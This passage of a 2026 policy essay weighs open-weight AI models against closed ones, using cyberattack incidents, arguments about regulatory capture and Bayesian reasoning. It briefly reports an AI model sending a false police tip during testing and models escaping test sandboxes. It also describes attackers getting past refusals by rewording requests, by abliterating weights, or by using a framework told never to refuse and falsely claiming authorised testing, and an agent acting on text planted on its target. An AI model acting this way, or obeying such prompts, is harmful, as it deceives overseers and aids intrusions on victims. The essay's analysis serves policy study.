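A closed model may also have contributed to the successful campaigns. The hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, access to the folders used for developing attacks, and Unit 42 noticed that these folders matched those campaigns. Unit 42 found no record of the conversations, so it couldn't confirm that Codex had helped. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. It also said it had disabled an account before Unit 42 got in touch, because it believed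 the account was linked to the campaign.

This supports the view that closed services can hinder hackers. Unit 42 thinks the refusals probably pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek, the most permissive option. But the hacker used DeepSeek's own commercial service rather than a private copy, so DeepSeek's staff had the same opportunity as OpenAI's to notice the attacks. The important difference in May 2026 was how the two companies ran their services.

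### JADEPUFFER's unidentified model

Michael Clark's *JADEPUFFER* (July 1, 2026) describes what the cloud security firm Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack driven from start to finish by a language model. The attacker, which Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER, broke into an exposed server used for building AI applications and went on to another organisation's database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying.

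Sysdig inferred from the attacker's behavior that an AI was at work. The attack code was full of comments explaining why each step was worthwhile, which people rarely write in code they plan to use once. After a failed login, the attacker worked out the cause and sent a correct fix of several steps within 31 seconds. It also acted on plain-language text that Sysdig says was planted on the target. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from programming manuals but also a working wallet, so Sysdig left open whether a model had repeated it from its training data.

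This is good evidence that a language model did much of the work, though Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) points out that a person, apparently an unskilled one, still directed it. None of the evidence identifies the model. Most capable models explain their code and correct their own errors, whether or not their weights are public.

JADEPUFFER returned later that month with ransomware designed to destroy trained AI models, including files in formats used to store open weights. Clark's follow-up, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (2026), linked the two attacks by the contact address in the ransom notes and again did not name the model. The security firm ZeroFox described an agent running on "stolen or rented access to commercial AI models." This is plausible, because the attacker searched the first server for access keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek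 and Google's Gemini. But thieves steal such keys for many reasons, and Sysdig said it couldn't see how the attacker had configured the agent. Until someone identifies the model, JADEPUFFER is evidence about AI and crime in general and shouldn't count for or against open weights.

### The Cairn attacks

The clearest case so far became public on November 12, 2026. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used Cairn, an open-source program meant for authorised security testing. Cairn gives a model a goal and a list of confirmed facts, lets it choose and carry out one action, adds the result to the list and repeats.

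*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. At ten of these organisations, they gained unauthorised access or obtained data, often after typing little more than a web address and a one-line goal. They used only Chinese open-weight models, with GLM-5.2 in 13 operations and two versions of DeepSeek V4 in the other 12.

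Cairn recorded access to more than a million members' records at an American teachers' union. The attackers also overwrote a document in a live ballot at an industry standards body and created administrator accounts at a semiconductor company. Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team did all this, and judges with moderate confidence that the purpose was to collect intelligence for China.

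In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no cyberattacks carried out with open models. By August 2026, open models were finding weaknesses in real organisations' systems and exploiting them to break in. The attackers seem to have found stronger models more useful, because they switched from DeepSeek's V4 Flash to the stronger V4 Pro when a target resisted.

The models mostly exploited weak passwords, badly configured cloud storage and flaws that the security industry had known about for years. Unit 42 thinks autonomous AI increased the number and scope of attacks without making them more complex. In at least one case, people helped at the start by supplying network addresses and shared passwords.

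A fair estimate of marginal risk would also have to account for the closed models available that summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches AISI's finding that the model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, and the hacker in the OALABS case had managed with models older than Opus 4.6. State hackers also appear to have still been using closed models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from that September describes a Russian-speaking operator who had used AI to automate attacks on military and diplomatic targets. The Cairn attackers could therefore probably have found a capable closed model, but they would have had to keep rewording their requests and might have lost their accounts mid-operation.

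The attackers had no such trouble with the GLM and DeepSeek models, which did not refuse. Cairn's standard instructions already tell a model never to refuse, and the attackers added a claim that every job was authorised testing. Zorz doesn't say whether the attackers ran the models themselves. GLM-5.2 needs so much hardware that a small team would probably have found it easier to pay a hosting service, but a government-backed team may have had its own machines.

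Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reported in October that at least three other groups had used Cairn. The term "open source" in headlines describes Cairn itself, which is an ordinary program that works with different models. Its victims therefore belong in the total for open models only if investigators find that the attack used an open-weight model.

### Uncensored models on Hugging Face

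A day before the Cairn report, the AI news site Transformer published *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. In it, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July, and that many were still there in November. Abliteration removes a model's refusals by altering its weights directly.

The count alone is not evidence of crime, because it includes models of every size and purpose, and many people want one that will write violent fiction or discuss drugs. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a popular tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. But *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), the first systematic study of uncensored language models, cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly build malicious services on them.

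In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its developer had openly advertised for offensive cyber operations, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Transformer article. The same developer's other "unrestricted" models stayed up, as did a version of GLM-5.3 from someone else who claimed to have tested its ability to write ransomware.

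Hugging Face's content policy forbids models meant for damaging systems, gaining unauthorised access or generating malicious code. A general-purpose model without refusals can do these things without being meant for them, so in practice the policy covers only developers who advertise such uses. The platform could forbid all uncensored models, but that would take a useful tool away from defenders. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, acknowledged that security workers use unrestricted models to investigate flaws, but still saw a clear risk in giving the models away. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the benefits didn't justify the risk.

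Removing uncensored models from Hugging Face would not have affected Cairn, whose operators apparently got everything they wanted from the ordinary versions. Uncensored copies will matter more if Z.ai and DeepSeek strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic found that a copy of GLM-5.3 with its restrictions removed complied with every harmful request in a test.

*Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an intruder replaced the DeepSeek model on Prime Intellect's hosting service with an uncensored copy, whose refusals had been removed. The company disclosed the 53-hour swap in November. The copy scored the same as the original on two tests of ability, so customers doing normal work had little reason to notice. The intruder could use a ready-made copy because the model's weights were public.

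### Which rule would have stopped them?

A ban on American companies using Chinese models would have stopped none of these attacks. An American rule on releases would not have stopped them either, because the models came from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The only American open model in any of these cases is gpt-oss, which was used by researchers at New York University. If China had agreed to test models before release, the result would have depended on the standard. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, so a single limit on ability would have blocked both or neither. Blocking only GLM-5.2 would have required a stricter limit for open-weight models.

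The lack of monitoring when models are run privately is a reasonable argument for restricting open-weight models, but LameHug and knaithe are poor examples because both used hosted services. The known cases may be unrepresentative, since an attacker who runs a model privately leaves less evidence for investigators.

Duties on the companies that run models for customers fit the record better. Such a company could watch for signs of hacking, as OpenAI did when it closed the account linked to knaithe, and share what it learned with other hosts. Hugging Face might have caught LameHug this way, and DeepSeek might have caught knaithe. Monitoring wouldn't be reliable, though, because hosts can be slow to notice misuse, as Anthropic was with the Chinese espionage group in 2025, and a customer banned by one host can use the same open-weight model on another.

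An American law could impose this duty on Hugging Face, but only the Chinese government can impose it on DeepSeek's service in China. It has some reason to do so, because Knaithe's automated attacks targeted Chinese systems, and Webster thought attacks on such targets might make China reconsider its support for open weights.

Hosts would also have less to monitor as smaller models improve, because attackers could run them on their own hardware. The Qwen model in LameHug had 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on one good workstation, though GLM-5.2 still needs far more computing power. Victims could have stopped the attackers who used Cairn more easily than hosts could, since several had left weak passwords or unlocked cloud storage where a model could find them.

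## The charge of regulatory capture and the interests on both sides

Defenders of open weights have often responded to incidents by questioning the motives of the company that reported them. LeCun did so in November 2025, when he told Senator Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. The accusation comes from an old argument in economics that applies to companies on both sides of this dispute.

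### Stigler's account

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." This idea is now usually called "regulatory capture," though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

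Stigler argued that an industry can use the government's power to coerce to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, fix prices, or weaken substitutes for its product and promote goods that people use alongside it. Subsidies are less attractive because they draw new firms into the industry to claim a share. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political influence to seek control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

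He gave the example of butter producers, who want less margarine, a substitute for butter, and more bread, a complement to it. An open-weight model that a company runs for itself is a substitute for Anthropic's Claude, because the company may stop paying for Claude. It is also a complement to Nvidia's chips, because somebody has to buy chips to run it.

Stigler's main case was the regulation of American trucks, which had begun to take business from the railways. By the early 1930s every state limited their size and weight. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so the lower limit seems to have protected only the railways.

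Stigler also compared the weight limits across states. States allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where many farmers owned trucks, where the average rail journey was too long for trucks to compete well, and where more highways had a good surface. The result for highways suggests that concern about road damage also played a part, although he noted that states may have built better roads where trucks mattered more. The railways had selfish reasons to want the limits, but heavy trucks did damage roads.

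According to an anniversary assessment in ProMarket, Stigler overclaimed in his theory of regulatory capture, his statistics were crude, and within about a decade the United States had abolished much of the regulation that supposedly served the airlines and truckers. He also wrote about "the industry" as if its firms all wanted the same rules, but AI firms do not.

The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the capture argument, in which a rule can do good on balance and still reduce competition (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Large drug companies can far more easily afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective than small ones can, and the costs of the 2010 banking reforms led many smaller banks to close or sell.

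### Motive, effect and evidence

People who allege regulatory capture usually make three claims: that a company wants a rule for commercial reasons, that the rule would protect established companies, and that the evidence for the rule is unsound. Any of these can be true without the others, and each needs different proof.

To show a commercial motive, a critic can look at how the company earns its money and whether it ever supports rules that go against its own interests. A rule's effect on competition depends on its wording and the state of the market, not on who proposed it. Drug-testing requirements would favour large companies even if a patients' group had written the law. To show that the evidence is unsound, somebody has to check it.

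LeCun's remark about "dubious studies" and regulatory capture combined all three. But the best reason to doubt the espionage report was that it lacked technical traces, which would have been just as good a reason if a charity had written it. Likewise, the files that OALABS Research later obtained made the automation more believable, regardless of what Anthropic hoped to get from Congress.

A commercial motive justifies checking a company's evidence more carefully and giving less weight to anything outsiders can't confirm, but it doesn't make the evidence false. Little of the worry about open models and hacking depends on Anthropic's claims, because the measurements of how fast open models are catching up come mainly from the British AISI, which has no models to sell.

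A company can believe everything it says about danger and still propose a rule that ruins its smaller competitors, so its sincerity does not show that the rule is harmless to competition.

### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic has a clear commercial interest in this debate. Masnick (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that it sells access to closed models and has so far refused to release any open-weight ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and it was preparing to go public while businesses kept paying premium prices for its models. A nearly equivalent model that customers can download for free threatens those prices.

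Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, accepts that Anthropic opposes an outright ban, but argues in his headline that "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." He is especially scornful of the complaint about distillation. He regards distillation as learning from another model's answers, much as Anthropic's own models learned from other people's books, including pirated copies that led to a large legal settlement. He also compares open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. He argues that if American restrictions hold back American open models, developers will build the next generation of software on Chinese ones.

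The headline exaggerates. Amodei's July proposals would not stop a bank from running a permitted model cheaply on its own machines or retraining it, which are the main reasons companies choose open weights. But chips and distillation both help Chinese laboratories stay close to the best closed models. If the United States cut off both, an American company could still legally download the next Kimi, but that model would be further behind Claude. Anthropic would then face weaker competition without anyone banning an open model. This is the strongest version of Masnick's argument, and because it concerns the policy's effect, it holds even if Amodei is sincere.

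The critics' other good argument is about fixed costs. David Sacks has said that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks Anthropic's position is defensible in principle but agrees that a rich laboratory could bear the cost more easily than a small open-source team (*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026). As a hypothetical example, if a proper testing programme cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing, while a startup with $20 million would spend half.

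Testing could also be harder on open-weight models for a reason unrelated to size. A closed developer whose model fails can add filters, watch its customers more closely and try again, but an open-weight developer has to change the model itself. Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro suggests how difficult that is. A rule that treats both kinds of model the same could therefore still favour closed ones.

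Whether the rule is unfair depends on whether the danger is real. If a model would help people carry out serious attacks, publishing it is riskier because the developer loses control of it after release, and the burden rightly falls on the developer. If the danger is imaginary, the rule is only a barrier to competitors. Neither Stigler's theory nor Anthropic's share price can settle whether the danger is real.

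### Anthropic's reply

Amodei denied ever advocating a ban, which he called protectionist and ineffective, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). A company's denial is weak evidence of its motives, and the details of what it has asked for are more informative.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. If testing cost the hypothetical $10 million, a company that qualified by revenue would pay at most 2% of its AI revenue, and the startup would pay nothing.

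The same duties would fall on Anthropic, which would have to test its models, publish the findings, hire an independent evaluator and protect its weights. The government could block a dangerous model and impose fines tied to worldwide revenue. Anthropic took a similar position on SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, praising its exemptions for startups and smaller companies. Exempting these companies would make little sense if the aim were to keep newcomers out. Still, a successful newcomer would eventually outgrow the exemption, perhaps just as it became a serious rival.

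Mishcon de Reya calls this "the right structure" but doesn't think AI laboratories alone should set the thresholds. Setting them is difficult because a threshold based on company size exempts small firms whether or not their models are safe. A small laboratory that had cheaply distilled a very capable model could publish the model's weights without any testing. Anthropic itself says distillation makes this more likely.

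A Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025) would go further in this direction and base the rules mainly on the developer, for instance on its annual spending on AI research, rather than on the model's features. Such rules would be predictable and easy on newcomers, but they would leave the same gap. Amodei's July statement put more emphasis on what a model can do. That approach would close the gap, but someone would have to test small developers' models, and even a cheap preliminary test would put some of the burden back on the firms the exemption was meant to spare.

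None of this shows what Anthropic's executives privately want. Axios reports that in July the company joined more than 1,100 AI employees, many from its rivals, in asking the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" progress at the leading laboratories. Anthropic might be making a sacrifice because it fears its own technology, or it might benefit from a slower pace because it is already ahead. Most of its conduct is consistent with either explanation, so arguments about its motives are seldom resolved.

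### What the defenders of open weights stand to gain

The companies that signed the July letter on open weights have commercial interests too. Forlini, who reported on the campaign for Fortune, wrote that everyone opposing a ban on Chinese models had a business reason to do so, although some of the concern was probably genuine.

Nvidia organised the letter, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. More capable open models bring Nvidia more customers for its chips. It has another reason to want these customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its large customers, are trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips. Forlini suggests that users of open models could eventually become Nvidia's main buyers.

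Replit, another signatory, sells tools built on other companies' models, so it has an interest in having more sellers to choose from. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that Kimi K3 had been very good at design in early tests. This interest is at least close to the public's, since Replit's customers would also gain from lower prices.

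OpenAI and Google are more surprising signatories because they earn their money much as Anthropic does. They were missing from the first version of the letter but signed within days. Masnick says their absence had quickly become the main topic of discussion. Signing committed them to very little, since the letter didn't oblige them to publish any weights. Forlini thinks that OpenAI, having seen what happened to Fable 5, may really have been worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer. That would also explain why OpenAI could sign a letter against premature restrictions in July and ask Congress for mandatory testing in September. Clear rules that it had helped to shape would be safer for it than another order like the one in June.

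On September 3, about six weeks after the letter, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) cited the letter in support of the deal. He promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. As of December 4, Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

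If the deal goes through, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, will own the main site for distributing open-weight models, which hosts more than 3 million of them. Nvidia would have a direct interest in any rule requiring hosting sites to check or remove uploads, such as those Buytaert and MacCarthy proposed. It would also own the company whose experience in July is the best-known argument for letting defenders use open models.

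Nvidia's later offer to buy Hugging Face does not make Hugging Face's account of that investigation less reliable. But a reader who discounts Anthropic's warnings because it sells closed models should be equally wary when Nvidia says that open weights make everyone safer. The claims that need checking are the general ones each company makes about what more openness would do, because the companies have a stake in those claims and outsiders have the least evidence about them.

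### Four tests for a proposed rule

Since motives are so hard to establish, it is more useful to examine the rule itself. To see how it would affect competition, one can ask who bears the burden, who is exempt, and whether the people proposing it would have to obey it. One can also ask whether it would have prevented the incident they cite, which shows whether the evidence supports this particular rule.

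The proposed ban on Chinese models is the worst of the proposals. American businesses that use the models and the Chinese laboratories would bear much of the cost, while every American developer would be exempt, however dangerous its models. The officials considering the ban don't sell AI, so they would lose little. The ban also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack or the Cairn attacks.

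The ban resembles the truck limits in Texas and Louisiana in one respect. Officials spoke of preventing a crippling cyberattack, but the rule would depend on where a model came from rather than on how well it could hack. (Nationality is more relevant if the worry is a hidden backdoor or dependence on China.) But the ban fits Stigler's theory badly in another respect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably gain most from it, and all three publicly opposed it or signed a letter against restrictions. Catasta said a ban would "create an awful precedent," and the laboratories may also have reasoned that a government that can remove a Chinese competitor's model can remove theirs.

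Mandatory testing holds up much better against the charge of regulatory capture, at least in the form Anthropic proposed in June. The largest developers would pay for the testing, small ones would be exempt, and Anthropic itself would have to comply. The main doubts are whether an independent body would set the thresholds and whether open-weight developers could realistically pass.

It fits the incidents poorly, because a test before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. Anthropic's framework would also require developers to secure the whole environment in which they build models against internal and external threats. That duty might have helped, but it has nothing to do with open weights. The attack therefore supports testing open models only as a forecast of what they might do.

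### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said it translated the June framework into legislative language. Most critics complained that the draft was too weak, which counts against the view that Anthropic simply wants the government to crush its competitors.

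Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These thresholds follow California law. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

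The court would not have to defer to the department or the independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

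The four tests give mixed results. Large developers would pay for evaluations, as in the June framework, but could probably keep the price down. They would choose their own evaluators, who would need no licence. The payment couldn't depend on the result, and an evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a bill House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require standards and licences for evaluators. If the draft keeps the framework's limits on size, small developers would be exempt from all of this.

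Anthropic's bill would bind the company but also protect it, by freeing developers from state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Large developers would benefit most because those laws are mainly aimed at them. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft would also have overridden state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override made it harmful on balance. Hashim objects that Anthropic's version would override those laws and also stop the Commerce Department from ever setting its own standards, so that only Congress could tighten the rules.

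Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, although he liked the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape. Mowshowitz (2026) reached a similar view in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought the government should be able to take a dangerous model down immediately and argue about it in court afterwards.

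This fits Stigler's account of capture, but Sacks and LeCun alleged nearly the opposite, that Anthropic wanted harsh rules that would eliminate open models. A law that makes it hard to block any model would make it hard to block Kimi K3 too. The requirement of imminent danger would make open-weight models even harder to block, because the harm may come months after release, when a court order would be too late. The draft is therefore better evidence that Anthropic wanted protection from the government than that it wanted a law against its open-weight competitors.

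Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough," and said the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. On December 7 Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to. He said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. That may well be true, but lawmakers had the text, and its effects would have depended on its wording rather than his intentions.

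The draft would have done little about the Hugging Face attack once it was under way. Nobody died, and there is no public sign of damage close to $1 billion, so the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that something much worse was about to happen. The draft's containment rules might have helped earlier. The draft best fits the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's minor finding could hardly have met the threshold, and Anthropic would have had a hearing instead of 90 minutes' notice. Even this protection may be limited, because Cimino said the bill would leave in place the export controls that the government used in June.

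## What incident evidence can and cannot show about open release

Supporters and opponents of open weights have drawn opposite conclusions from the same incidents, sometimes before anyone knew which model was responsible. Six questions help readers work out what an incident is evidence for.

1. Which model took part, and how sure are investigators?
2. Did it make a difference that people could download the weights?
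3. What would the person have used otherwise?
4. How typical is the event?
5. Would the proposed rule have prevented it?
6. What did open models do for the defenders?

Investigators often cannot reliably tell which model was used in an attack. The best evidence is the attacker's own files, which investigators had for the OALABS hacker and for knaithe. The style of an attack can suggest that a language model was involved, as it did with JADEPUFFER, but it is weak evidence of which one.

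People tend to answer the second question too quickly. The attacker may have used a published model through a hosted service, in which case the host could have cut off access. A lack of refusals doesn't settle the question either, since customers can also fine-tune some closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes from this that restricting distribution is the wrong approach, but it overlooks a closed developer's ability to close accounts.

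The third question applies the idea of marginal risk to a single case. Analysts who ask it about one release after another can miss the cumulative risk, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that small increases can add up even when every release looks acceptable. If, hypothetically, each of twelve releases raised the number of attacks by 3%, the total would rise by about 43%. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation, so the warning comes partly from a model developer.

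In the table below, the answers to the fifth question are about the rule people proposed in response to the case. If they proposed nothing specific, the answers are about a limit on publishing weights.

| Case | Model, and how surely | Did public weights matter? | Likely alternative | How typical? | Would the rule have prevented it? | Open models in the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama leak, 2023 | LLaMA, certain | Yes, but little known harm | Weaker open models | Unusual: a leak, not a release | No; hosting the model might have | None known |
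| ChatBIT, 2024 | A 13B Llama, version disputed | Yes | Chinese models, at least by late 2024 | Several similar studies | Only by stopping the original release | None known |
| Abuse images, 2023–26 | Open image models, shares unknown | Yes | Hosted tools, which many offenders avoid | Common | Partly; old copies remain | None known |
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen 2.5-Coder, named in the malware | No, hosted copy | Commands written by hand | Early example | No; monitoring by the host might have | None known |
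| PromptLock, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, certain | Yes, in the design | Not applicable | Research project | No harm to prevent | None known |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Claude, on Anthropic's word | No | Perhaps a weaker open model | Unclear | No | None known |
| Grok images, 2026 | Grok, certain | No | Open image models | Many users | No | None known |
| OALABS hacker, 2026 | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, from files | No | Perhaps Qwen 3.6 | One hacker, 14 or more victims | No | None known |
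| Fable and Mythos withdrawal, 2026 | Both, certain | They would have kept the models available | Kimi K2.7, for the reported flaws | One case | Published standards might have | Kimi K2.7 stayed available |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | OpenAI's models, confirmed | No | Not applicable: nobody ordered it | Very unusual | No | GLM-5.2 analysed the logs |
| Kimi K3 launch, 2026 | K3, certain | No known harm at launch | GLM-5.2, somewhat weaker | Not an incident | No harm to prevent | None known |
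| TeamT5's Chinese groups, 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek, some unknown | Not shown | DeepSeek's paid service | Several groups | No | None known |
| knaithe, 2026 | DeepSeek, from files | No, hosted service | Codex, which refused some requests | One hacker | No; monitoring by the host might have | None known |
| JADEPUFFER, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Early example | Unknown | None known |
| Cairn attacks, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, good evidence | Perhaps; hosting unknown | A closed model, with more refusals | Others used Cairn, models unknown | Business ban no; release test perhaps | None known |
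| Prime Intellect swap, 2026 | Uncensored DeepSeek, disclosed by the host | Yes, a ready-made copy | None as easy | One case | Only by stopping the original release | None known |

The abuse images are the only case in which the answer to the second question is clearly yes and the harm is serious and on a large scale. The Cairn attacks would be the next strongest case if investigators found that the attackers ran the models themselves.

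The last column is nearly empty, but this is weak evidence that open models seldom help defenders, because a company that quietly deals with a break-in has little reason to announce which model it used.

### Misuse that nobody sees

The table can include only events that somebody noticed, and misuse of a closed model is easier to notice because the developer can check its own records. Suppose, for illustration, that in one year criminals misuse closed models 10 times and open models 40 times. Developers detect half of the closed cases, while victims and security firms detect one in twenty of the open ones. The public hears about 5 closed cases and 2 open ones. Someone counting news reports would conclude that closed models were misused more, when open models were in fact misused four times as often.

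If the detection rates were known, one could correct the record by dividing each count by its rate:

closed models: 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10

open models: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40

But nobody knows the real detection rates. If outsiders caught one open case in five, the same 2 reports would imply only 10 misuses, as many as with closed models. Chance also matters when the counts are this small. If there were 40 misuses and each had a one-in-twenty chance of being detected, there would be about a 13% chance that the public heard of none. A short list of known cases is therefore compatible with a lot of hidden misuse or very little, and people who claim that there must be a lot still need evidence.

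Closed developers also miss incidents or detect them late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered production incidents in general, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often monitoring misses deliberate misuse.

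The record also depends on which companies disclose incidents, so a developer that looks hard for problems and publishes them will seem more dangerous than one that does neither. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping their test environments, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean their models had never escaped. By September, Meta had disclosed incidents of its own, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

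Developers of open models can get some information about misuse indirectly. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar closed services, checking modified copies on public sites, and putting a fingerprint in the weights so that investigators can recognise models derived from the original, though they admit that fingerprints are harder to preserve in open models. Otherwise, investigators depend on victims' records and the traces attackers leave. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless criminals, such as knaithe.

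### How far one incident should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. One asks how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, and how likely it would be if the belief were false. If the two probabilities are close, the evidence should change the belief only slightly, however alarming the event was:

P(belief, given the report) = P(report if true) × P(true) ÷ [P(report if true) × P(true) + P(report if false) × P(false)]

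In this example, which uses invented numbers, someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that publishing the weights of capable models leads to many more serious cyberattacks than offering the same models as closed services. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, that claim is true in 300 and false in 700.

A newspaper then reports that criminals have used an open-weight model to break into a company. Criminals try most of the tools they can get, so such a report was likely to appear eventually whether or not the belief is true. Its probability might be 95% if the belief is true and 80% if it is false.

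- The belief is true and the report appears in 95% of 300 worlds, which is 285.
- The belief is false and the report appears in 80% of 700 worlds, which is 560.
- Among the 845 worlds with a report, the belief is true in 285, or about 34%.

The report should raise this person's estimate from 30% to 34%. A report of another similar attack should raise it even less, because the first has already shown that such attacks happen and reach the newspapers. Ten articles about the same attack count as one piece of evidence.

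Suppose the starting probability that public weights make a substantial difference to attackers is 30%, or 300 of 1,000 possible worlds. Investigators then learn from an attacker's complete records that several closed models refused to help, that rewording the requests didn't work, and that the attacker then downloaded an open model and succeeded. Such a case would be much less likely if public weights made little difference, so say its probability is 40% in each of the 300 worlds and 10% in each of the other 700. It would then appear in 120 of the 300 and 70 of the 700. Public weights would make a substantial difference in 120 of those 190 worlds, which raises the probability from 30% to about 63%.

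The second case changes the belief far more because it largely rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the attacker would have managed with a closed model. However, the OALABS hacker got past refusals by rewording requests, and a more patient attacker might have done the same here.

No known cyberattack matches this description. In the knaithe case, OpenAI says it refused requests, but the hacker then used DeepSeek's hosted service, and the automated attacks failed. In the Cairn case, the models are well identified and the attacks worked, but nobody has shown that the attackers tried closed models first. Offenders' explanations of why they avoid hosted image tools fit the description much better, but they concern a different kind of model and a different crime.

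The same reasoning applies to defensive successes. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that open models help defenders much more than vetted access to closed models would. A company then announces that it used an open model to investigate a break-in. Many companies use these models and their supporters are keen to publicise good results, so such an announcement was likely whether or not the belief is true. Say its probability is 95% if the belief is true and 85% if it is false. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the announcement appears in 475 of the 500 where the belief is true and 425 of the 500 where it is false, so the probability of the belief rises only to about 53%.

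An incident would be more informative if a company had vetted access, refusals still stopped its work, and it contained the damage only because it had an open model. With invented probabilities of 40% and 15%, the counts would be 200 and 75, and the belief would rise to about 73%.

Hugging Face's investigation falls between the two. It is stronger evidence than an ordinary success story because closed models refused a large part of the work, but the company had not arranged vetted access beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened their rules for approved defenders, so the case is less useful for predicting what would happen now. Someone who dismisses the Cairn attacks as an anecdote should be just as cautious about this investigation.

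### Whether to wait for harm

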